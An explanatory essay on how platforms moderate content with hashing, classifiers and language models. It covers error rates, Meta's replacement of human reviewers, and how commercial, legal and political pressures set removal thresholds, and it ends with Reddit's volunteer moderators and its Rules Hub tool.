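Suppose Ana posts a photo of a kitchen knife with the caption "Touch my leftovers again and you're dead, Tom." Read literally, the caption is a death threat, but her flatmates would see a joke about food. Platforms differ in the details, but a large one might handle her post roughly as follows.

The platform first compares the photo with material it has already judged. Software turns the image into a short code, called a hash, which stays nearly the same if someone resizes the picture. If the code matches an entry on a list of known child abuse images or terrorist propaganda, the platform blocks the upload. Matching is fast and rarely misidentifies an image, but it can't detect new material, so it won't flag the photo of Ana's knife, which isn't on any list. It also can't distinguish sharing an extremist video to praise it from sharing it to report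 on it.

The platform then runs a classifier, a program trained on posts that people have labelled as breaking or not breaking a rule. The classifier outputs a probability that a new post breaks the rule, and Ana's post gets 0.82 for threats. The platform might delete everything above 0.95, leave up everything below 0.50 and check the rest. Companies choose these thresholds partly for commercial and legal reasons.

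A language model can do the check. In a method called policy-as-prompt, the platform gives the model the written rule on threats, the post and any replies, and asks whether the post breaks the rule. If Tom has replied with laughing emojis, that is a good reason to clear the post. In 2025 Meta was already using language models to take posts out of the human review queue when it was sure they broke no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

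If the decision goes against Ana, the platform may delete the post, show it to fewer people or suspend her account. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the platform to tell her why and to file a record in a public database. Human reviewers handle some uncertain or serious cases. Ana can also appeal. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people at the company still make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account.

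### Changing a classifier and changing a prompt

An engineer can make a classifier stricter or more lenient in moments by moving its threshold, but changing what it treats as a threat takes much longer because it contains no written rule to edit. If a company decides to allow joking threats between friends, people have to label many examples under the new rule, and engineers have to retrain the classifier. Moving the threshold is a poor substitute because a joke may score higher than a veiled but serious threat, so a threshold lenient enough to allow the joke would also allow the serious threat.

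With policy-as-prompt, staff can add a sentence that allows joking threats between friends, test it on old posts and start using it the same day. However, a small edit may unintentionally change other decisions, and the model has to infer who counts as a friend. Language models also often give a verdict without a dependable probability, which makes it harder to make the whole system slightly stricter or more lenient.

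Meta's system seems to mix the two methods. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta's language models learned from past decisions by human reviewers. A model trained this way might keep applying an old interpretation of a rule after staff rewrite the rule.

Prompts also concentrate the power to change rules. Thousands of human reviewers have to learn each new rule, and they can object to it or go easy on some people who break it. With a prompt, a few staff could change a rule for billions of users in an afternoon. They could drop a bad rule just as quickly.

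### Why rare violations lead to many wrong removals

Suppose that users publish one million posts, 1% of which break a rule, and that a classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts.

- Of the 10,000 posts that break the rule, the classifier catches 9,000 and misses 1,000.
- Of the 990,000 innocent posts, it flags 9,900.

If the platform deletes everything the classifier flags, it catches 90% of violations (the classifier's recall), but only 48% of its removals are correct (the classifier's precision). The classifier's accuracy, the share of all posts it judges correctly, is 98.9%, but this figure is misleading because a program that never removed anything would score 99%.

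The platform could have people check the 18,900 flagged posts, but at a minute each this would take 315 hours. It could instead raise the threshold for flagging posts. Suppose the classifier then catches 60% of violations and flags 0.05% of innocent posts. It would make 6,000 correct removals and 495 wrong ones, which raises precision to 92%, but 4,000 violations would stay up.

Meta's own figures look similar. Precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). EU rules also require large platforms to report how well their automated moderation performs. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci compiled these reports for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). Facebook reported a recall of 52%, so its software missed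 about half of the violations. YouTube reported 99% accuracy on users' posts but a recall of only 0.15%, which, taken literally, means its software missed almost every violation.

Even a low error rate affects many people. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrong removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced that quarter. That could mean up to 100 million wrong removals for every 100 billion pieces.

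### How much of the work software does

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion moderation decisions from the previous 180 days. The 367 platforms that submitted these decisions, including online marketplaces, had marked 43% of them as fully automated.

The 43% figure for automated decisions is unreliable because platforms describe their own decisions, and they do so inconsistently. Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million entries from eight large social media platforms. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their separate transparency reports described extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, yet it also reported making practically all of them on the day the post appeared, which the researchers call implausible.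 The true share of automated decisions may therefore be well above 43%.

TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 178 million of them through automated detection, and later reinstated 8.8 million, IT-Online reports. It had 3,738 human moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026).

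### Meta's replacement of human reviewers

In January 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that automated scanning for every kind of violation had caused too many mistakes, and Meta promised to rely on it less. But in March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI over the next few years and use fewer outside contractors. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the new AI tools are built on large language models, and the contractors include Accenture.

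Meta reported that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the older systems covered about 80 languages. Meta promised to deploy them only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods.

In late June the Financial Times reported that Meta aimed to have AI do more than 90% of its review work for some content formats by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, according to the summary in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Informants suggested that Meta mainly wanted to save money to help pay for its AI investments,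 which Meta denied. In Meta's tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

Meta employees described a different experience to the Guardian in November. They said that the AI handled nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts it should have left up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams had lost a third or even half of their staff, and users found it harder to get a bad decision corrected. Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional.

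Both accounts could be true, because total mistakes can fall while mistakes in some languages rise. Suppose human reviewers made 1,000 mistakes, 900 in widely spoken languages and 100 in others. If AI cut the 900 to 670 but doubled the 100 to 200, the total would still fall by 13%, to 870.

Test results for each language would help settle the matter. Facebook and Instagram report error figures for all 24 official EU languages, which do not include Arabic, for example. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues co-chair the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, they urged Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

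### Speed, consistency and reviewers' health

No plausible workforce could carefully read everything people post on these platforms. Software can check a post before anyone sees it, which matters for scams and videos of killings. It can also combine clues that a person would miss. In one of Meta's tests, someone logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step would have looked harmless to a reviewer, but the AI recognised the combination as a takeover.

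Software can also treat similar posts alike. Human reviewers often disagree, and a user whose post is removed while a near-identical one stays up has a fair complaint. But one software fault can affect everyone at once, whereas thousands of reviewers working separately are unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same day. Late in 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for a period that Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes as very brief.

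Automation can also spare people harmful work. Reviewers may spend their shifts looking at murders and child abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Harrison Dupré notes that Meta has also outsourced this work to poorly paid teams in Kenya. Many contractors will lose their income, but the job itself is hard to defend.

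These reviewers were paid to apply a company's rules to strangers, often in other countries, not to enforce the norms of a community they belonged to. Replacing them with AI therefore weakens the tie between enforcement and users' interests less than replacing neighbours or volunteers would.

### What counts as a mistake

Meta measures precision by having people label a sample of the posts it has removed. They judge whether each post broke Meta's policies, and a third labeller decides when two disagree, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). A precision of 91% means that the labellers agreed with about 91% of the removals. Precision does not measure whether users would interpret the policies the same way or want them at all.

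In July 2024, Facebook announced that it had lifted a ban on posts containing the Arabic word "shahid", usually translated as "martyr", unless they broke another rule. If Facebook removed a post that contained the word but broke no other rule, labellers would have had to count the removal as correct under the old policy but would count it as a mistake under the new one.

Counting successful appeals can miss wrongful removals, because a wrongly removed video is restored only if someone objects or the company notices the error itself, and many users don't bother to appeal. TikTok (2026) cited successful appeals for under 5% of removed videos as evidence of its accuracy.

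*Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) reports how 106 Arab annotators judged posts that Facebook had removed. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, many Arab users accused Facebook of censoring posts that supported the Palestinians. The researchers invited users to submit their removed posts and collected 448 usable ones, 82% of them about the conflict. Ten paid annotators assessed each post without knowing that it came from Facebook or that anyone had removed it.

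The annotators first compared each post with an Arabic summary of Facebook's rules and found no violation in 59% of these judgements. They then gave their own opinion, and 71% of the time they would have left the post up. At least seven of the ten annotators found no violation in 53% of the posts, while at least seven found one in 33%.

The annotators mostly agreed that Facebook should remove hate speech, including attacks on Jews, and all ten wanted to remove a post insulting Indians. They disagreed with Facebook mainly about posts that supported Palestinians or Palestinian armed groups. Some of Facebook's decisions look like errors, such as removing a post that urged Muslim women to seek education. In other cases, the dispute is about the rule itself. Facebook bans praise for organisations it considers terrorist, and an annotator who regards Hamas as a legitimate resistance movement will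 not see praise for its founder as a violation. A more capable model might correct the errors, but if it applied Meta's policy faithfully, the disagreements over the rule would remain.

The study can't show how often Facebook wrongly removes Arabic posts in general. Its participants chose which posts to submit, and 93% of them already considered Facebook highly biased. Only 4% of the responses came from Palestine. The posts also predate Meta's language models, and the researchers could not separate removals by software from removals by people. The annotators agreed only moderately when they applied the rules, and less when they gave their own opinions, so there was no single Arab judgement for Facebook to match.

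Still, if Facebook had relied on these annotators to enforce its rules, most of the 448 posts would probably have stayed up. Arab users could not withhold enforcement, so they resisted in other ways. Some wrote in an old form of Arabic script without dots, which the software could not read. Others gave Facebook's app one-star ratings, and its score in Google's app store fell from 4.0 to 2.3 in less than a month. Meta later published an independent review of its conduct during the fighting and committed to carrying out ten of the review's 21 recommendations in full.

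## Commercial and legal pressures on moderation rules

Moderation software estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, and the platform decides how high that likelihood must be before the post is removed. That threshold depends on how much the platform stands to lose from removing acceptable posts and from leaving up posts that break the rules. Advertisers, payment companies and governments can change those losses even when the written rules stay the same.

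### How costs set the removal threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a post breaks a rule. If the platform removes the post, there is a $1-p$ chance of a false positive, which costs the platform $c_{FP}$ in complaints and lost activity. If it leaves the post up, there is a $p$ chance of a false negative, which costs it $c_{FN}$ in fines, lost advertising or bad publicity. Removal is cheaper on average when $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ is less than $p\,c_{FN}$, which means:

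$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a platform loses nine times as much by leaving up a post that breaks the rule as by removing one that doesn't, it minimizes its expected losses by removing any post with more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule.

Removing an innocent post also causes a loss to the writer, but the platform bears little of it. Suppose the writer's loss is 8. If the platform had to count this, the total loss from a false positive would also be 9, and the threshold would be 0.5.

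If each of 100 posts has a 30% chance of breaking the rule, removing them all takes down about 70 innocent posts and costs the platform 70. Leaving them up costs it 270, so it removes them. If it also counted the speakers' losses, the total loss from removal would be 630, and it would leave the posts up. The platform can also ignore losses caused by the posts it leaves up. Someone who receives a death threat suffers harm that may never appear in the platform's accounts, and leaving that harm out makes the threshold for removal too high.

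The same costs determine how much checking is worthwhile. With costs of 1 and 9, a platform that follows the formula loses only 0.9 on average on even the most doubtful post, so it won't pay more than 0.9 for a perfect check. With costs of 9 and 9, it would pay up to 4.5.

If outside pressure leads a platform to treat a missed violation as nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, rather than equally bad, its threshold for removing a post falls from an estimated 50% chance of a violation to 10%. The platform starts removing posts that fall between those values, and users who notice stop writing similar ones, so the norm people follow in practice becomes stricter.

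### Advertisers

In early 2017 The Times of London reported that YouTube was showing well-known brands' ads alongside extremist videos. The British government, the Guardian and then large American companies such as AT&T suspended their advertising there. YouTube gave advertisers more control over where their ads appeared and tightened its checks on which videos could earn money. In 2018 it stopped sharing ad income with channels that had fewer than 1,000 subscribers or 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year, whatever their videos were about.

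YouTube could satisfy advertisers by leaving a video up but cutting off its income. Losing income is still a sanction, and creators adapted to it. Some began to say "unalive" instead of "kill", for example, because they believed software would penalise the ordinary word. In early 2020 YouTube restricted advertising on many videos about the coronavirus under a policy for sensitive events, then relaxed the restriction within weeks.

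Like the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model, the advertisers needed to agree on what deserved a boycott. In 2019 their international federation set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which published a shared list of content categories. For each category, the list described material that no advertiser should support and levels of risk that each brand could accept or refuse. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed in 2020 to adopt common definitions. One category was "debated sensitive social issues", so the list covered more than illegal or dangerous material.

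Pressure from advertisers does not always work. More than 1,000 advertisers joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech in July 2020, but Facebook had millions of others, and its revenue that quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. In August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers, alleging an illegal boycott, and within days the federation closed its Global Alliance for Responsible Media.

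Better control over ad placement may also weaken the pressure from advertisers, because an advertiser whose ads never appear beside abuse has less reason to care whether the platform removes it. When Meta relaxed its rules in January 2025, the advertising agency Code3 (2025) suggested that brands wanting extra safeguards hire outside firms such as Zefr.

### Payment companies

A platform can replace an advertiser much more easily than it can replace Visa or Mastercard. In 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout objected that Steam, the largest store for PC games, carried games that depicted rape and incest. The group said Steam had ignored its complaints, so in July it published an open letter to payment companies.

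Within days Steam banned content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many games. Itch.io, a smaller store, hid everything marked as adult, including works without any sexual violence, from its search and browsing pages while it reviewed the material.

Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required the stores to restrict anything. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that payment processors had rejected its policy of selling legal games and had cited a Mastercard rule about transactions that could damage the brand. Both accounts could be true, since a card network can write a vague rule and the processors and stores that depend on the network can interpret it cautiously. A developer then has trouble finding anyone who will admit to making the decision.

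The stores' caution makes financial sense. Suppose a game brings its store $500 a year, and losing card payments would cost the store $10 million. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance that the game causes this is an expected loss of $1,000, so the store is better off without the game, though it may be legal and harmless.

Players who opposed the removals signed petitions and called the card companies in large numbers. About a week after hiding the adult works, itch.io began listing the free ones again because they required no payment.

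### European and British law

The EU's Digital Services Act lets anyone send a platform a notice that explains why a post is illegal. A platform that ignores a well-founded notice can become liable for the post. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest platforms can also be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, and that the Act creates a risk that platforms will remove too much.

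The Act also makes false positives slightly more expensive. Platforms must handle complaints about removals and can't decide them by software alone. If a user takes a dispute to an independent body and wins, the platform pays the body's fees. But if one wrongful removal in 1,000 went that far and cost the platform €100, wrongful removals would cost it an average of just 10 cents more each.

So far, there is limited evidence that the Act causes over-removal. The first fine, €120 million against X, was for misleading "verified" badges and poor transparency, not for leaving illegal posts up. Direct orders are also rare for a platform of Facebook's size. Meta (2025) lists 1,965 orders from EU authorities concerning illegal content on Facebook, including 407 about fraud and scams and 391 about hateful conduct.

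The quality of users' notices matters a great deal, but few people know which law a post might break. Sekwenz and colleagues asked 450 people to report illegal posts, some with help from an AI assistant. When the assistant made mistakes, people chose the right law more often if it had given arguments for and against several laws than if it had recommended one. An error-prone assistant that recommends a single law could therefore lead to many mistaken notices.

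Some countries require restrictions on a much larger scale. Meta restricted over 84 million items on Facebook and Instagram worldwide under local laws in the second half of 2024, according to its transparency report. Meta put the figure for the second half of 2025 at over 27 million. The fall came mainly from fewer automated blocks in Indonesia.

Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It also requires a platform to treat a post as illegal if there are "reasonable grounds to infer" that the post is an offence, a much lower standard than a criminal court would use.

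Since July 2025 the Act has also required platforms to keep children away from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Within about a week, the BBC found that X and Reddit were also hiding some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine from users who had not proved their age. X had also restricted a speech made in Parliament about grooming gangs. Adults could still see this material after an age check.

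### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty, and a platform that breaks it risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The Act protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith, but it gives the person who posted the image no formal way to contest the removal.

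Suppose each missed removal has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to the full penalty, for an expected cost to the platform of $53. If a wrongful removal costs the platform $1, the formula gives a threshold of about 2%.

An experiment on X shows how much legal liability can affect moderation. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes how researchers led by Qiwei Li posted 50 AI-generated nude images and reported them while posing as the fictional people shown. X removed all 25 of the images reported as copyright violations within 25 hours, but after three weeks it had removed none of the 25 reported under its own policy against non-consensual nudity.

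The test took place in 2024, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, so the new Act did not affect the results. The test was small and covered only X. But the two sets of images were similar, and the most likely explanation for the stark difference is that X risked legal liability only if it ignored the copyright claims. Many real victims can't make copyright claims, because the copyright in a photo usually belongs to whoever took it.

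Copyright law also suggests how removal duties work once they are routine. Microsoft reports that in the first half of 2026 its search engine, Bing, accepted copyright removal requests for 99.71% of about 255 million web addresses. The figure covers only requests that met the legal requirements, and most may have been justified. Still, a system that so rarely refuses requests is easy to abuse. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a false copyright notice that briefly took down a news story about a search-marketing firm. Butler (2026), in *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth*, accuses politicians of using such notices to hide critical reporting.

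Critics expect the same abuse under the Take It Down Act. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) accepts that non-consensual intimate images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Others worry that platforms will do too little. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* argues that the Act's ambiguous requirements let companies do the minimum needed to avoid FTC action.

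The first months of the TAKE IT DOWN Act have not settled this. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by NCOSE, which campaigned for the law, reports the first seizures of website domains. In late September the FTC was still inviting complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and had apparently not yet sued a platform for missing the 48-hour deadline. Wrongful removals are even harder to assess because, as Techdirt (2026) points out, the Act doesn't require platforms to publish removal figures.

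### Meta's rule changes of January 2025

Politicians can influence moderation without passing a law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress in 2024 that officials in the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed the company to remove posts about COVID-19. Donald Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison if he interfered in the 2024 election.

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and allow more speech on topics such as immigration and gender. Its new rules let users call gay and transgender people mentally ill, for instance. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, he answered, "Probably." Zuckerberg (2025), *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, instead complained that governments and established media had pushed for more and more censorship, and said he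 wanted to return to free expression.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*, Meta also announced that it would require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed a post. For less serious violations, it would wait for a user's report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, welcomed the admission that automated moderation made mistakes, some of which had censored LGBTQ+ posts. But the EFF (2025) hoped that Meta would relax its restrictions evenly, not just on controversial topics in US politics.

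A higher threshold should produce fewer false positives and more false negatives, and Meta's first figures fit this. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta removed less content and said it had halved its mistakes, while violent content, bullying and harassment increased on Facebook. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in US mistakes at more than 75%.

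The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a much larger increase in abuse aimed at US lawmakers. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the changes, and bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900. Meta responded that hateful conduct had not become more prevalent during 2025 (The Star, *Watchdog*, 2026).

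Neither side's figures are decisive. The group counted comments with a classifier that was about 79% accurate, and a rise in total comments in a tense political year could explain part of the increase. Meta measures prevalence against its current rules, which it had just narrowed, so its figure could stay flat while lawmakers received more abuse.

Better software can sometimes avoid the trade-off. Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from about 0.1% in late 2025 to under 0.08% by mid-2026, while the overall share of removals that were correct held steady.

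The new administration also pressed for removals. In October 2025, after demands from the Justice Department, Facebook took down a group that tracked immigration officers in Chicago, and Apple removed an app that did something similar. Techdirt reports that a court later found that such demands violated the First Amendment. The government had therefore pushed Meta both to remove speech and to leave it up, depending on who was speaking.

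### What platforms gain by leaving posts up

Provocative posts can earn money. If a post brings the platform a gain of $g$ for as long as it stays up, whether or not it breaks a rule, removing it forfeits that gain and the threshold becomes:

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}+g}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

With costs of 1 and 9 and a gain of 3, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

The size of this gain probably varies by platform. In a field experiment that Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues reported in 2025, a browser extension hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Users spent less time on the sites, saw fewer ads and wrote posts that were less toxic. But in two trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) found no such change in behaviour.

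Advertising fraud is a more direct example. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents showing that Meta banned suspected scam advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. When the software was less certain, Meta charged the suspected advertisers higher prices instead. By the formula without $g$, a threshold of 0.95 makes sense for a company that loses 19 times as much by banning an honest advertiser as by keeping a fraudulent one. Victims of the scams would be unlikely to accept that ratio. Meta called the documents a selective view of its work, and it has reported removing more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained.

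### Whose preferences get through

These pressures can also be an indirect form of human sanction. Advertisers leave partly because they expect their customers to object, and legislators answer to voters. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. In a survey of 2,564 Americans (Kozyreva et al., 2023), most respondents would have removed most of the harmful false posts they saw. Without this pressure, a platform could more easily ignore the public.

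A boycott gives more influence to people whose participation brings in more money. In late 2023 Facebook earned about $68 per user in the US and Canada in a single quarter, compared with less than $6 in the Asia-Pacific region. Advertisers therefore have much more reason to consider what offends Americans than what offends Indonesians. Payment companies respond to whoever can threaten their reputation, which can give a small, organised group more influence than the many players who never contact Mastercard. As in Hadfield and Weingast's market, moderation rules have to satisfy the people whose cooperation the platform needs.

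Voting spreads influence more evenly, though not to everyone the rules affect. Britain plans to ban under-16s from major social media platforms from spring 2027. Critics writing for Techdirt argue that the ban will cut them off from educational videos and distant friends. Most of those affected are too young to vote. Foreign users have no vote either, even if a platform applies one country's rules everywhere.

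Even when a law is popular, its popularity is weak evidence of how many enforcement mistakes the public would accept. Nearly everyone may want platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, but Congress did not ask voters how many lawful pictures they would give up in exchange. A neighbour who enforces a norm has to weigh that trade-off in each doubtful case. Advertisers and legislators usually don't see the doubtful cases, so the platform makes the trade-off for them, based on its own costs.

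Legislators could change those costs by making platforms pay for wrongful removals. In the Take It Down example, raising the cost of a wrongful removal to $53 would lift the threshold from 2% to 50%. That would probably be too high for intimate images, since a platform can restore a lawful picture but can't undo the harm to a victim whose image has spread. The case for charging platforms is stronger for news and political argument, where a post restored a week later may have lost its audience.

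## Volunteer moderators and the tools that replace part of their work

Most Reddit moderators, unlike the contractors who review posts for Meta, are unpaid members of the communities they moderate, and they write many of the rules they enforce. Reddit has more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits, and over 130 million daily visitors, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). In its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, filed in California in 2023, Reddit called self-moderation the most scalable approach it had seen. In August 2026, the company began offering a tool that lets a language model do part of the enforcement.

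### How a community makes and changes a rule

Suppose a subreddit for home bakers bans self-promotion, and Nadia posts a link to a rye bread recipe on her own blog. A member reports the post, which sends it to the moderation queue, a list of everything that members or filters have flagged. The moderator can't tell from the post alone whether Nadia is a regular or an advertiser, so he looks up what else she has written. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 moderators and found that most regularly leave the queue to check a user's history, the surrounding conversation or past decisions.

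The moderator approves Nadia's post, which links to her own blog, because she has answered dozens of questions about sourdough. A second moderator removes it because she thinks a link to one's own blog is self-promotion whoever posts it. They argue about the post, ask the members for their views, and rewrite the rule to let people share their own work on Fridays.

Wikipedia works in a similar way, except that its editors also write the encyclopedia. An editor who dislikes a change can undo it, and the two sides argue on the article's discussion page. If they can't agree, they can ask other editors to comment. Administrators, whom the editors choose, may block anyone who undoes other people's work on a page more than three times in 24 hours. Editors also debate the policies, and in August 2025 they agreed that administrators could delete obviously AI-generated articles that nobody had checked,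 without the usual week of discussion.

Newcomers to such communities often don't know the rules. In a study published in 2019, Nathan Matias tested the effect of posting them in 2,190 discussions on r/science, a subreddit about new research. Software randomly chose which discussions would open with a message that listed grounds for removal, such as jokes and medical advice, and mentioned the subreddit's 1,200 moderators. Moderators still decided which comments broke the rules, and a comment counted as compliant if they left it up. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of complying without the message. The message raised this by about 8 percentage points and also increased the number of newcomers who took part.

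*Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025), which covers 67,545 rules in 5,225 subreddits, found that members' views of how their community was run improved immediately after it added a rule. The effect faded after six months.

### Norms that most of Reddit shares and norms that it doesn't

Written rules don't fully describe what moderators enforce, so Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues, in a 2018 paper, studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had deleted from 100 large subreddits. They trained a separate program on each subreddit's removals, then checked which comments the other subreddits' programs would also have removed.

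Some norms, such as those against racist slurs and personal attacks, held almost everywhere, and the researchers called these macro norms. Meso norms were shared by a group of subreddits, and micro norms were specific to one or a few. For instance, a joke that would be welcome on most of Reddit breaks the rules of r/science.

A language model trained on much of the internet can probably detect a breach of a macro norm without instructions. It is more likely to make mistakes with micro norms, especially unwritten ones. A community also most needs its own moderators for these norms.

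### How often moderators disagree

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement among moderators using the public moderation logs of 24 subreddits, which recorded 4.3 million approvals and removals over five years. About one in seven cases was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions on the same item. Disputes were especially common over trolling and "brigading" (users of one subreddit descending on another to disrupt it), where the verdict depends on what the user intended.

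When two moderators disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had on average served 51 days longer. Alipour and colleagues see such disputes as a way for teams to set precedents and train new members. The true rate of disagreement may be higher than one in seven, since many decisions look undisputed only because no second moderator checked them.

In many of the disputes, a person was correcting a bot. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the item 95% of the time, and a person then usually restored it. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of disputes that involved bots, 46% and 87%, both large.

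The researchers also asked six language models to decide 24,000 of these cases. On a scale where random guessing scores about 0.5, the best model scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without a dispute and 0.51 on cases where they had disagreed.

Those scores probably understate what a current system could do. The models were small or are now old, and they saw only the comment, the rules and a description of the subreddit. Human moderators would also have looked at the conversation and the user's history. The researchers argue that better models may not help much because disputed comments are inherently harder to judge, but their measure of difficulty also relies on the comment's text alone. The logs come mostly from political and controversial subreddits that chose to publish them, and they end in November 2022.

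### From keyword filters to Rules Hub

Reddit's moderators automated much of their work long before language models could help. A volunteer wrote the first version of AutoModerator in 2012, and Reddit later built it into the site. Moderators give it patterns to look for, such as a word, a link or a very new account, and it flags or removes whatever matches.

AutoModerator can't tell what a word means in context. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, it removed a comment containing "entrenched" because one subreddit's filter for transgender topics looked for the letters "tren". MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that the researcher Shagun Jhaver and his colleagues interviewed 16 moderators about the tool and found that people still had to correct its mistakes.

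Even so, moderators rely on it heavily. They removed over 81 million items in the second half of 2025, 68.6% of them through automated tools, according to *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, a post by ailewu, a member of Reddit's policy team. They removed the other 25 million or so by hand.

Since March 2026, Reddit's Post Guidance has been able to warn people before they publish a link that breaks a subreddit's rules, and another tool suggests reasons for moderators to give when they remove a post (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

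Reddit announced Rules Hub on 5 August 2026. Moderators write a rule in ordinary language, and a language model judges whether a post violates the rule's intent. This is the policy-as-prompt method, with volunteers writing the policy. According to Reddit's announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, moderators can "decide what happens when a rule is triggered (send to queue, filter, or remove)". They can also test a rule on old posts before switching it on, and read logs of what the system did and why.

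Reddit tested Rules Hub for several months with moderators from more than 700 subreddits. It then opened the tool to all new subreddits and plans a wider release later in 2026. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that the tool is optional and that Reddit says it isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Reddit has also promised not to change existing enforcement until moderators have helped show that the replacements work.

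Some moderators doubt that Rules Hub can replace AutoModerator. Scott reports in *Reddit mods* that one called AutoModerator "load bearing" and complained that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. A Reddit vice president conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, but said that moving subreddits over was still the goal.

Better software could help newcomers. To keep out spam, many subreddits automatically reject posts from people whose accounts are new or who have earned few votes from other users. Reddit calls these requirements "invisible barriers" and hopes that improved detection will let communities rely on them less. These barriers turn away honest newcomers as well as spammers, so a model that judged the post itself could be fairer, provided spammers didn't learn to evade it.

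### The argument that the tools break a feedback loop

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that prompted moderation could weaken self-government even if volunteers still write the rules. Moderators learn what a rule does by applying it. If a model applies it for them, they lose this knowledge and revise the rule less well.

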